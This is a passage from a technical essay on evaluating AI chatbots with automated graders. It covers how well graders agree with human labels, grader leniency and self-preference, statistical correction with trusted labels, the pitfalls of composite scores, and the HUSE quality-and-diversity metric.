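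These studies count a model as wrong when it disagrees with the human label, but on a dimension that people judge badly, the label itself may be wrong. If several models reject a label that a tired annotator assigned, the models may be right. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noisy labels or unwritten rating conventions could explain part of their result. On one set of assistant replies, the model graders agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.66, with partial credit for near misses, but agreed with the human labels at an average of only 0.31. An evaluator can't tell from these two numbers whether to believe the graders or the labels.

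The problem also predates language-model graders. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) found in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* that automatic metrics' rankings of systems were much closer to one another than to human rankings, so reporting a second metric added little information.

A second grader still helps find hard cases. In *CulturalRiddles*, when the two graders disagreed on an answer, human annotators also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as on the other answers. An evaluator could spend part of a small expert budget on answers where the graders disagree and the rest on a random sample of the others.

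### Leniency and self-preference

A grader's errors matter more when they mostly go one way, but overall accuracy hides leniency almost completely when little of the feedback being graded is invalid. The model graders in *Beyond Consensus* typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback on students' programs but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader with exactly those rates would still be right about 91% of the time, and one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

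Using many graders helped only a little. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models vote and rejected feedback if at least four marked it invalid, which raised the share of invalid feedback caught to 30.9%. The strictest single grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. These models are old, and newer ones may be stricter.

An evaluator can also make a grader lenient by accident. Many grader prompts include a few examples with the correct verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers the same and varied only how many of the examples were acceptances. Prompts with mostly acceptances raised the grader's acceptance rate to as much as 29.5 points above the human consensus, while prompts with mostly rejections had no comparable effect. An easy remedy is to balance acceptances and rejections in the examples and average the results over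 at least four sets of examples.

Automated graders can also be harsher than people. On six of the seven sets of graded ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch used, Jev and the three other graders all gave lower scores than people did. An evaluator therefore has to measure the direction of the bias on the dimension being scored.

Self-preference, a model's tendency to score its own outputs too highly, is harder to measure because a model that ranks itself first may actually be the best. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared outputs that people had scored equally and adjusted for each grader's general strictness. Across more than 5,000 outputs and nine models, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs and those of related models too highly, while Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low.

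This method is only as reliable as the human scores. Suppose a model often states falsehoods confidently, and both the annotators and the model's own grader rate them as accurate. The grader's high scores will then match the human scores and appear justified. For factual accuracy, the evaluator should therefore test for self-preference with trusted labels, or avoid the problem by choosing a grader unrelated to the systems under test.

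### When the averages match and the items do not

A scorer's average can be close to the human average even if the scorer is unreliable on individual items, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Evaluators still often defend scorers by comparing these averages. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) provide a small but clear example in *Unjamming Deferrals*. They built JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams, and tested it on 43 questions. Three people and a GPT-5.4 grader scored the answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness (support from the policy documents) and for correctness.

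| Dimension | Human average | Grader's average | Kappa | Answers with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 1.632 | 1.667 | 0.400 | 28 of 39 |
| Correctness | 1.240 | 1.442 | 0.144 | 18 of 43 |

On groundedness, the average human and grader scores differ by only 0.035, yet the grader gave a different score from the human consensus on 11 of 39 answers. The annotators agreed closely with each other, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.87, so unreliable human scores do not explain the mismatch. On correctness, the averages are further apart, and agreement on individual answers is barely better than chance.

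Canceling errors are harmless if the evaluator needs only one system's average and the errors cancel equally well for every system. Farinas and colleagues found that the second condition can fail. They also tested a version of the same chatbot that ran at full numerical precision on another service. With this version, the human raters' average correctness score rose from 1.240 to 1.434, but the automatic grader recorded a much smaller improvement. The grader therefore scored the weaker version, which the university app used, too high. Its agreement with the human raters on correctness also rose with the full-precision version, to a kappa of 0.463.

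Farinas and colleagues also checked for self-preference. GPT-5.4 graded a wider comparison of seven models, including itself, and ranked itself first. Two graders from other companies also ranked it first, which supports the result. But its lead over the second model was 0.067, less than the 0.08 by which scores varied between runs, so they could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

### Correcting the average with trusted labels

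If the evaluator can get trusted labels for a random sample, they can correct the scorer's average as well as check it. This is the statistical correction mentioned at the start, and its usual name is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that it gives valid confidence intervals for large samples however bad the scorer is. The estimate for an average is:

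corrected average = average automated score on all items + average of (label − automated score) on the labeled items

Suppose a scorer passes 90% of 10,000 answers from a health chatbot, and doctors label a random 200 of them.

| | Doctors pass | Doctors fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 166 | 14 |
| Scorer fails | 2 | 18 |

The scorer passes 180 of the 200 (90%) and the doctors pass 168 (84%), so the average difference is −6 points and the corrected pass rate is 84%. The doctors' labels alone would give the same answer here because the scorer happened to pass 90% of the whole set too. If the sample had been unusually easy, with the scorer passing 93% and the doctors 87%, the labels alone would have given 87%, but the corrected estimate would still be 84%.

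The correction also makes the estimate more precise. The corrected estimate's standard error is the square root of (variance of the differences / number of labels + variance of the automated scores / number of items). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for pass-or-fail labels. The scorer and the doctors disagree on 8% of the labeled answers, so the variance of the differences is 0.08 − 0.06², or 0.0764. The variance of the automated scores is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The standard error is therefore √(0.0764/200 + 0.09/10,000), or about 2.0 points. With the labels alone, it would be √(0.84 × 0.16/200), or about 2.6 points, and the evaluator would need about 340 labels instead of 200 to bring it down to 2.0.

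The same table shows how lenient the scorer is. It agrees with the doctors on 92% of the answers, but it fails only 18 of the 32 answers that they fail (56%). Because the doctors failed so few answers, the standard error of that 56% is about 9 percentage points.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use these error rates to test whether a system's true failure rate is below a safety limit. They estimate how often the scorer flags bad outputs and how often it flags good ones. In this example, the scorer flags 56.25% of bad answers, 1.19% of good ones, and 10% of all answers. The true failure rate is then (10 − 1.19) / (56.25 − 1.19), or 16%, which matches the corrected pass rate. They acknowledge that their method has less statistical power than some forms of prediction-powered inference, but it lets the evaluator see what is wrong with the scorer.

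Both methods need labels for a random sample of answers. If the doctors label only the answers for which the scorer had low confidence, the average difference will apply only to those answers. The evaluator should also correct each system's scores separately, since the JAMN Bot results show that a grader can score one version of a system more leniently than another.

### How many labels the scorer can save

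Chaganty and colleagues tested an earlier form of this correction on summaries and answers to questions, and it reduced the cost of human judgments by only 7–13%. They proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could guarantee a better result without further assumptions. Their formula gives the factor by which the scorer reduces the number of judgments needed:

(1 + *γ*) / (1 − *ρ*² + *γ*)

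Here *ρ* is the correlation between the scorer and the ideal human score on individual outputs, and *γ* is the annotators' noise relative to the real variation between outputs. With no noise, the correlation must reach about 0.71 to halve the number of human judgments needed. On one system's answers, the correlation was only 0.31, even though the metric tracked people's average scores for whole systems well.

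Modern graders often do much better than the word-matching metrics of 2018, but annotator noise limits how many judgments even a perfect scorer can save. For the correctness of answers, *γ* was 0.95, so by the formula a perfect scorer could only about halve the number of judgments. This limit matters here because annotators are likely to be noisy on dimensions they judge badly. A better labeling task can help more than a better scorer. When annotators corrected the summaries instead of rating them on a scale, *γ* fell from 1.00 to 0.36.

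Later studies report larger savings, with conditions:

- Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, found that metrics used alone agreed with human evaluation on only about half of the comparisons between systems. Combining them with human ratings gave the human result in 95% of cases with about half the usual ratings. Some of that saving probably came from stopping early on pairs with a clear winner.
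- Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that when comparing two systems, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automated score differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%.
- Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, correction can save at most half the labels. A grader with web search may escape this limit when it checks a model that answered from memory.

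With very few labels, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a common version that uses the labels to set the scorer's weight. For normally distributed scores, this version beats the labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. The threshold is about 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. Mani and colleagues also found that the version's confidence intervals tend to be too narrow unless the evaluator uses separate labels to set the weight. A small sample can also miss the scorer's errors. If the scorer and the doctors agree on all 20 labeled answers, the formula treats the scorer as perfect, although a disagreement rate of up to about 14% would be consistent with that result.

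### Why biased labels correct towards the wrong value

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labels are right, though it assumes nothing about the scorer. With enough labels, the corrected average approaches the average label, however accurate the scorer is. Suppose that the true pass rate of the health chatbot is 78%, but annotators without medical training miss some of the errors and pass 84%. With 200 of their labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 88%. With 2,000 labels, it narrows to between 82.7% and 85.3%, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain. If the scorer were right, the correction would introduce an error of six points.

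The damage is worse when the annotators' bias differs between systems. In the earlier example of misleading style, annotators ranked a confident system above a more accurate but cautious one. A perfect grader would rank the cautious system first, but correcting its scores with the annotators' labels would put the confident system ahead.

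## How averaging hides a weak automated score

Even without trusted labels, an evaluator can reduce the effect of the automated scorer's errors by averaging, but this also shrinks the differences between systems. A 10-point error in one of four components moves the total by 2.5 points, which is B's whole lead over A.

Statisticians know this problem and several related ones from composite indicators, which combine many measures into one number. Governments and newspapers use them to rank countries and universities. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

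### Written weight and effective weight

A component's weight in the formula can be a poor guide to its influence on the ranking. Suppose the evaluator tests many chatbots. Their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on each of the three human components and 12 points on the automated one, and the four components are independent. Each component's share of the variance in the average is then

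*w*²*σ*² / (the sum of *w*²*σ*² over all components)

where *w* is the written weight and *σ* is the standard deviation between systems. With equal weights, the automated share is 144 / (4 + 4 + 4 + 144), or 92%, although its written weight is 25%. For independent components, this share is what psychometricians have called the effective weight since the late 1960s.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, they account for 78% of the variance in the total. The same thing happens in published rankings. In a 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence, by a related measure. In an index of sustainability, two components had equal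 stated weights, but holding one fixed would have reduced the variance in the total by about two-thirds, while holding the other fixed would have reduced it by less than a tenth.

Putting every component on a scale from 0 to 100 does not solve this, because scores on the same scale can have very different spreads. The spread also depends on who or what does the scoring. In the short-drama benchmark, Shi and colleagues found that automated scores for the best and worst models differed by an average of 1.22 points on fidelity to the input, but by only 0.42 on cinematic expression, the narrowest gap of the five headings. Human scores also varied most between models on fidelity, but cinematic expression came second. Replacing people with a program can therefore change the effective weights even if the formula stays the same.

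Human components often rise and fall together, partly because of the halo effect, and this increases their combined influence. In the example with many chatbots, however, the automated share would still be 80% even if the three human components were perfectly correlated.

If health chatbots differ mostly in accuracy, then accuracy should decide most of the ranking, so a large effective weight is a problem only when the spread in scores comes from the grader. Suppose the chatbots' true accuracy has a standard deviation of only 6 points and independent grading errors produce the rest of the spread. The errors then have a variance of 144 − 36 = 108, which is 69% of the variance in the total "human evaluation" score.

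The evaluator could lower the written weight of accuracy until all four components had the same effective weight. This would require weights of about 5.3% for accuracy and 31.6% for each human component, and A would then beat B by 0.5 points. But the lower weight would shrink real differences in accuracy as much as it shrinks grading errors. Equalizing effective weights can also be impossible when components are correlated. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would match the stated priorities of five indices, and four of the indices would have needed negative weights.

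With only two systems, each component's contribution can be expressed more simply as a percentage of B's 2.5-point lead. Clarity contributes −20%, helpfulness and tone −10% each, and accuracy 140%. The general formula for effective weights, which accounts for correlation, gives the same figures. Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure because negative values cannot be shares of a variance.

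A component near its ceiling has the opposite problem. If a lenient grader gave both chatbots 98 for accuracy, A's total would be 85.75 and B's 84.75. Both totals would be more than four points above the human averages, yet the accuracy scores would not separate the chatbots. Readers who saw the higher totals and knew that accuracy made up a quarter of the weight might conclude that both chatbots had passed a meaningful test.

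### Missing uncertainty

Suppose each human component has a standard error of 1.5 points for each chatbot, as it would with about 180 ratings and a standard deviation of 20. The evaluator reports no standard error for accuracy, perhaps because a program scores it and there are no raters to disagree. If the errors are independent, each total has a standard error of √(3 × 1.5²) / 4, or 0.65, and the difference between the totals has a standard error of 0.92. B's lead of 2.5 points is then 2.7 standard errors, which looks convincing.

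But if the grader scored B's accuracy 10 points too high, the lead disappears. The same error in both chatbots' scores would cancel out, so the risk comes from errors that affect one chatbot more than the other. The grader could make such errors if one chatbot words its answers more confidently or is related to the grader.

The calculation leaves out sampling error and uncertainty about the grader's bias. Another set of questions would have given different accuracy scores. If the standard error of these scores is 2 points for each chatbot, B's lead falls to 2.2 standard errors. If the evaluator thinks the grader's bias could plausibly differ between the chatbots by about 5 points, and treats that as another standard deviation, the lead falls to 1.5 standard errors.

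Testing more answers reduces the sampling error but not the bias. Running the grader again on the same answers shows only how consistent it is. Trusted labels for each chatbot let us estimate the bias instead of guessing it. In the earlier example, 200 labels from doctors gave a corrected score with a standard error of about 2 points. If the chatbots' accuracy scores were still 76 and 90 after correction, with that precision, B's lead would again be 2.2 standard errors.

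### Agreement figures that cover only part of the total

Agreement among the annotators covers only the dimensions they rated, which are clarity, helpfulness and tone. If the components vary as in the example with many chatbots, 92% of the variance in the total comes from the automated score. Readers may therefore mistake high reported agreement for evidence that the total is reliable.

Measuring agreement on the total makes this worse, because the evaluator adds the same automated score to every annotator's ratings. Suppose the average of one annotator's three ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points across answers, and two annotators' averages have a correlation of 0.30. The automated score has a standard deviation of 30 and is unrelated to the human ratings. After weighting, the human and automated parts contribute equally to the variance of each annotator's total. The human parts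 correlate at 0.30, and the automated parts correlate at 1 because they are identical. The two totals therefore correlate at 0.65, more than twice the correlation between the annotators' own ratings.

A high correlation for totals can also hide weak agreement on single dimensions. Shi and colleagues' main result is a correlation of 0.918 between the automated and human scores for each model's average total, averaged over the six production stages. As with the storyboard images described earlier, agreement on individual items is much lower, at 0.379 for totals and 0.146 for plausibility. The 0.918 correlation supports ranking models by their totals, but it can't show that the scorer judges plausibility well.

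Agreement may not carry over to new material either. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, cite a study of metrics that check whether a summary is faithful to its source. The metrics correlated with human judgments at 0.45 to 0.59 on news but at −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. Similarly, a grader that agrees with people about general knowledge could fail on drug interactions, even though both tests would be labelled "factual accuracy".

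### Circular validation

A hybrid total labeled as human favors graders that resemble the automated grader inside it, as in the example of a second team validating its grader. We can calculate the size of this effect for the usual test, in which researchers average each system's scores and correlate the metric's averages with the human averages. Dai and colleagues call this test the system-level protocol.

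Suppose a total averages four uncorrelated components, three human and one automated, each with variance *σ*². The covariance between the automated component and the total is *σ*²/4, and the total's standard deviation is *σ*/2, so their correlation is (*σ*²/4) / (*σ* × *σ*/2) = 0.5. A scorer unrelated to every human rating would therefore appear to agree moderately well with people. If the three human components correlate with each other at 0.5, the correlation between the automated component and the total falls to 0.38, still well above the automated component's true correlation of zero with the human ratings.

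Unequal spreads make the result far more misleading. When components are independent, each one's correlation with the total is the square root of its effective weight. If the three human components each had a standard deviation of 2 and the automated component had one of 12, the automated component would correlate at 0.96 with the "human" total, while the average of the human components would correlate at only 0.28.

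Published scores from *MetaRigor*, the medical meta-analysis system, show the same effect on a smaller scale. Across the six systems and variants that Xie and colleagues tested, the grader based on DeepSeek correlates at about 0.75 with the human total and about 0.92 with the composite of human and automated totals. Six is too few for a precise estimate, and part of the increase comes from the second grader. The remedy is to validate a grader only against components that people scored.

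### Good scores that offset bad ones

In an average with equal weights, ten extra points for tone make up for ten lost points for factual accuracy. The OECD handbook points out that people usually think of weights as measures of importance, but in an average they determine how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another. Giving accuracy a weight of 40% and tone 20% would only change the rate, so that two extra points for tone would make up for one lost point for accuracy.

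A hypothetical third chatbot, C, writes very well but gets many facts wrong. It scores 92 for clarity, 90 for helpfulness, 95 for tone and 50 for factual accuracy. Its average is 81.75, which is higher than A's.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that changing the weights cannot stop a system that fails a critical dimension from outranking one that does not. If that dimension has a weight *w* below 1, a system that scores 0 on it and 100 on everything else has a total of 100(1 − *w*), so it beats any system that scores lower than that on every dimension. For example, if accuracy has a weight of 25%, a chatbot that is always wrong but otherwise perfect gets 75 and beats one that scores 70 on every dimension. The proof shows only that such pairs can exist, not how common they are.

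Less extreme cases occur. Among the image models that Shi and colleagues tested on single frames, seedream-5.0-pro and nano-banana-pro had almost the same total. All the scores below are automated and out of 5.

| | seedream-5.0-pro | nano-banana-pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the input | 3.56 | 3.17 | +0.39 |
| Internal consistency | 3.92 | 3.89 | +0.03 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.34 | −0.60 |
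| Visual quality | 3.52 | 3.79 | −0.27 |
| Total | 3.64 | 3.62 | +0.02 |

A studio that needs images to follow a script closely would prefer the first model, and one that has trouble with impossible anatomy in its images would prefer the second. Shi and colleagues conclude that total scores are suitable for sorting models into tiers but misleading for choosing between individual models.

Even the sign of the 0.02-point gap depends on the weighting. The total counts every dimension equally, so headings with more dimensions have more weight. If the four headings had equal weights, nano-banana-pro would lead by 0.11. The OECD handbook warns that equal weights for individual measures produce unequal weights for the groups they belong to.

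Across the benchmark, the automated scores agreed with human scores much less on plausibility than on fidelity, so the 0.60 gap in plausibility may be less trustworthy than the 0.39 gap in fidelity. Readers can account for this only if the evaluator publishes both scores.

### The case for a single number

Anyone choosing a single chatbot has to weigh its qualities against each other, and a published formula at least lets other people dispute the weights. According to the OECD handbook, a composite is also easier to interpret than many separate measures, easier to explain to the public, and helpful for following progress over time. A later OECD publication defends composites on the same grounds but warns that users often misinterpret them because they cannot see how the developers built them.

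The handbook warns that a composite can hide serious failings, but also that ignoring dimensions that are hard to measure can lead to bad policy. A ranking of health chatbots by clarity, helpfulness and tone alone would put C first by more than ten points. An evaluator therefore has good reason to include an automated accuracy score in the total, provided there is some protection against the problems above.

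### Testing the safeguards on the chatbots

Three safeguards are common: a minimum score for each critical dimension, a geometric mean instead of the ordinary average, and a second ranking that excludes the automated component. The table shows the results of applying them to all three chatbots, with a minimum of 80 for factual accuracy.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 76 | 90 | 50 |
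| Ordinary average | 80.25 | 82.75 | 81.75 |
| Meets the accuracy minimum | No | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean | 80.17 | 82.61 | 79.19 |
| Average without the automated score | 81.67 | 80.33 | 92.33 |

#### Minimum scores

A minimum accuracy score stops a system from making up for inaccuracy with politeness. Lonkar recommends setting the minimums before seeing any results and using the total to rank only the systems that meet all of them. In the example, only chatbot B does. With a minimum of 75, A would also qualify and the total would decide between them, so the minimum matters as much as the weights. It should be based on what the chatbot's users can tolerate. An evaluator who sets it after seeing the scores can choose a value that makes a particular chatbot win.

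The comparison with the minimum should also allow for uncertainty in the score. Suppose B's 90 is the pass rate from the earlier correction example, where doctors' labels lowered it to 84 with a standard error of 2 points. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on B's accuracy is then about 80.7, which clears a minimum of 80 by less than 1 point, while the uncorrected score clears it by 10.

An average accuracy score can still hide rare but dangerous answers, which may need a limit of their own. If none of *n* independent answers is dangerous, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 200 answers, that is 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 answers with no dangerous ones among them, and about 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Lonkar notes that several separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence in all of them together.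 With four such limits, a simple correction raises the number of answers needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 437.

These figures assume that the scorer detects every dangerous error. If it detects only 56% of them, finding none in 200 answers is compatible with a true rate of 2.6%. The minimum for average accuracy also depends on correct scoring. If B's true accuracy were 78 but the grader reported 90, B would wrongly pass.

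#### Geometric mean

The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, and a single low score reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary average. Using it moves chatbot C from second place to last. For C, a point of accuracy counts as much as 1.9 points of tone, whereas in the ordinary average the two count equally. A chatbot with an accuracy of 0 would get a total of 0 however well it wrote.

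But it barely affects the comparison between A and B, whose scores all lie between 76 and 90. B still leads by about 2.4 points. The Human Development Index, a UN ranking, switched to a geometric mean in 2010 to limit how far a strength could offset a weakness. Similarly, when Paruolo and colleagues recalculated it with an ordinary average, the relative influence of its three components did not change.

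The geometric mean still allows some compensation, as the OECD handbook makes clear. It also does not correct errors in the reported scores. If the grader had wrongly given C 90 for accuracy, C would have a geometric mean of about 91.7 and win easily.

#### Ranking without the automated score

Of the three safeguards, only this one helps reveal how much a conclusion depends on the grader. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating a composite with individual measures left out, with different weights, and with different ways of combining the scores. Without the automated score, A beats B by about 1.3 points, so the original result depends on the grader. This does not make A the better chatbot. The second ranking can test the first but not replace it, because it also puts C far ahead of both.

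The evaluator can learn more from the test by calculating how large an error would change the result. B loses its lead if the grader overstated B's accuracy relative to A's by 10 points. If the only error were the six points that the doctors' labels removed from B's score, B would still lead by 1 point. B also wins if accuracy has any weight above about 8.7% and the human components share the rest equally. The ranking is therefore not very sensitive to the weight but could be sensitive to the grader's errors, so the evaluator should spend the remaining budget on trusted labels rather than on debating the formula.

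We can try this on real data using the scores that Xie and colleagues published. People and automated graders scored each manuscript on the same seven dimensions, and factual fidelity had a stated weight of 25%, the same as accuracy in the chatbot example. Replacing only the human scores for factual fidelity with a grader's creates a hybrid score like the chatbot evaluator's.

| | All seven dimensions from people | Factual fidelity from the DeepSeek grader | Factual fidelity from the GPT-5.6 Luna grader |
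|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 86.00 | 87.25 | 86.63 |
| OpenHands | 77.50 | 78.13 | 76.88 |
| MetaRigor without its programmed rules | 70.25 | 74.63 | 69.00 |
| meta-pipe | 68.13 | 76.25 | 66.88 |

With the DeepSeek grader, OpenHands' lead over meta-pipe shrinks from 9.4 points to 1.9, and meta-pipe overtakes the version of MetaRigor without programmed rules. With the Luna grader, the order matches the human ranking, and OpenHands leads meta-pipe by 10 points. MetaRigor comes first in every column, so its first place does not depend on who or what scored factual fidelity, but the order of the bottom two does. The human scores alone are not enough to determine which grader is closer to the truth.

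## Measuring quality and diversity in one test

In the totals discussed so far, somebody chose how to combine the components. For text generation, Hashimoto and colleagues instead derived the rule from a definition of what the total should measure. Their score, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), covers both quality and diversity. A system is diverse if it can produce the full range of good outputs instead of only a few. Annotators provide the evidence about quality, and the model's own probabilities provide the evidence about diversity, which annotators cannot see.

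### What one output does not show

Annotators who read one output at a time cannot tell whether a system repeats itself or copies its training data. Researchers often tried to fix this by reporting a separate diversity measure. Hashimoto and colleagues counted 26 papers on text generation at the 2018 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Six used only human evaluation, 14 combined it with a diversity measure, and six had no human judgments.

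Their main objection to the combined approach is that the two scores often described different outputs. The diversity measure was often perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts reference text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Researchers calculated perplexity from the probabilities a model uses when it samples words at random. But annotators rated text produced by beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence and gives much less varied results. A paper could therefore report good perplexity and high human ratings even if no single way of running the model achieved both.

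The measures also have individual faults. If an otherwise perfect model cannot produce one of the test sentences, its perplexity is infinite. Another common measure counts distinct short word sequences across all prompts, so a model with one memorized reply per prompt can score well if the replies differ from each other.

### Deriving the score

Suppose a classifier receives either a text from the model or a reference text, usually written by a person, and must predict which it is. A coin toss decides which text it receives. If the model writes exactly as the reference writers do, even the best possible classifier is wrong half the time. The ideal score is twice the best classifier's error rate, so it runs from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (identical).

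The best guess depends on only two numbers: the probability of the text under the model and its probability under the reference. If the reference probability is higher, the classifier should guess "reference", and otherwise "model". Nothing else about the text can improve the guess. For each text, the classifier's chance of error is half the smaller of the two probabilities, which gives

ideal score = sum over all texts of the smaller of *p*(reference) and *p*(model)

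For example, suppose people answer a greeting in four ways, each 25% of the time, and a model always uses the first. The overlap, and therefore the ideal score, is 0.25. An annotator who knows how people talk but not how the model does would find nothing wrong, because people use that reply too. A classifier with only the annotator's knowledge would be wrong half the time, and the model would get a perfect score of 1.

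The evaluator can calculate the model's probability for a sentence if the model is open to inspection. Nobody knows the reference probability, so Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 crowdworkers rate how typical each sentence was, from "invalid" to "very typical", and averaged the ratings. On sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentences occurred, even though up to 20% of the individual ratings looked careless.

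To estimate the score, they took 100 reference sentences and 100 from the model. Each sentence became a point whose coordinates were its average typicality rating and its log probability under the model divided by its length. They rescaled both coordinates to the same spread. For each sentence, a program then found the 16 nearest other points and guessed that the sentence came from the same source as most of them. HUSE is twice the share of wrong guesses.

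### Separating quality from diversity

Running the same procedure on the human ratings alone gives the quality score. The diversity score measures how much the guesses improve when the program also sees the model's probabilities:

diversity = 1 + HUSE − quality

The shortfalls in quality and diversity therefore add up to the shortfall in HUSE.

Hashimoto and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors likely words. At temperature *t*, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 88% and 12%.

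| Task | How the system produced text | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Summarization | Temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Dialogue | Temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dialogue | Temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings | Temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings | Copied from the training data | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

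The summarization task was to write headlines for news stories. At temperature 1.0, the classifier mislabeled 58 of the 200 sentences when it had only the ratings, and 53 when it also had the probabilities. The model's main problem was quality, where it fell short by 0.42, compared with 0.05 for diversity.

At a temperature of 0.7, the classifier made 92 mistakes using the ratings alone, close to the 100 expected from guessing. An evaluator with only human ratings would have concluded that the headlines were almost as good as real ones. When it also had the probabilities, the classifier made 26 mistakes. The shortfall was now 0.08 for quality and 0.66 for diversity, and HUSE had fallen by 0.27, about half. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the two HUSE scores have standard errors of about 0.06 and 0.05, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Averaging quality and diversity would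 have given 0.63, more than twice the HUSE score.

One of the real headlines was "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Crowdworkers rated it 4.3, the same as the model's own headline for the story. But at a temperature of 0.7 the model would almost never have written it, because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's president and general manager. Ratings of the model's headlines could not have shown that it rarely writes headlines like this one.

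The last row of the table shows the copying problem. The system retrieved existing endings from the training data and scored three times as high on quality as the model that wrote new ones, but its HUSE score was zero.

The subtraction depends on annotators noticing every defect in quality. If they miss one that shows up in the probabilities, the formula counts it as a lack of diversity. Careless ratings can therefore raise the quality score and lower the diversity score of an unchanged model. The paper also makes a small error in its figures for a fourth task, writing single news sentences. It reports HUSE as 0.86, quality as 0.88 and diversity as 1.02, but the formula gives a diversity of 0.98.

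### Limits of the method

A classifier with poor information makes more mistakes, which raises the HUSE score. Apart from sampling error, HUSE is therefore never below the ideal score. A low score is good evidence that the model's text differs from the reference text, however careless the annotators were, but a high score may only mean that their ratings were too noisy to reveal the difference.

The method also treats the reference as the ideal, so a model that writes better headlines than the journalists did loses points because its headlines can be distinguished from theirs. Hashimoto and colleagues say the reference can come from experts, which helps only if the evaluator can get enough expert text.

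Access to probabilities is a bigger obstacle now than in 2019. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google withdrew them from its Gemini models starting with 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic has never provided them for Claude. OpenAI has deprecated them for its reasoning models, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that some closed services return probabilities only for text the model has just generated. HUSE also needs them for reference sentences the model didn't generate.

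For reasoning models, even the developer can only estimate the probability of an answer, because it is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to that answer. Many systems also discard unlikely words before sampling, so some reference sentences have a probability of zero. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MAUVE* that it is unclear how to use HUSE in that case.

The test also needs many ratings. Hashimoto and colleagues collected 20 for each of 200 sentences, or 4,000 in total, which cost about $160 per test at one dollar for 25 ratings. They found that 50 test examples were often enough. Ten raters per sentence were enough for story endings, where the model was easy to spot, but summarization needed more than 20. All four tasks involved single sentences, and 20 ratings of a page-long answer would cost far more.

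### What later work does instead

Later research has confirmed the problem more often than it has adopted the solution. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, prove that scoring outputs one at a time cannot rule out extreme repetition. Suppose an evaluator gives each output two scores, such as fluency and variety of vocabulary, and averages each score over many outputs. Each possible output is a point on a graph of the two scores, and a system's averages lie inside the shape that the points span or on its edge. The best trade-offs lie on the edge, and a system can reach any place on a given edge by producing the two outputs at its ends in the right proportion. So a system that only ever writes two texts can match the best possible averages.

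*SOL* (2026) shows the failure on real text. It started with 3,000 web passages and gradually replaced them with copies of a single passage. Generative perplexity, which measures how well another model predicts the text, improved from 14.1 to 8.9. The usual measure of word variety within each passage hardly changed.

Most benchmarks still evaluate one output at a time. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) examined 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% evaluated models on a single output or the best of several.

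#### Showing raters a set

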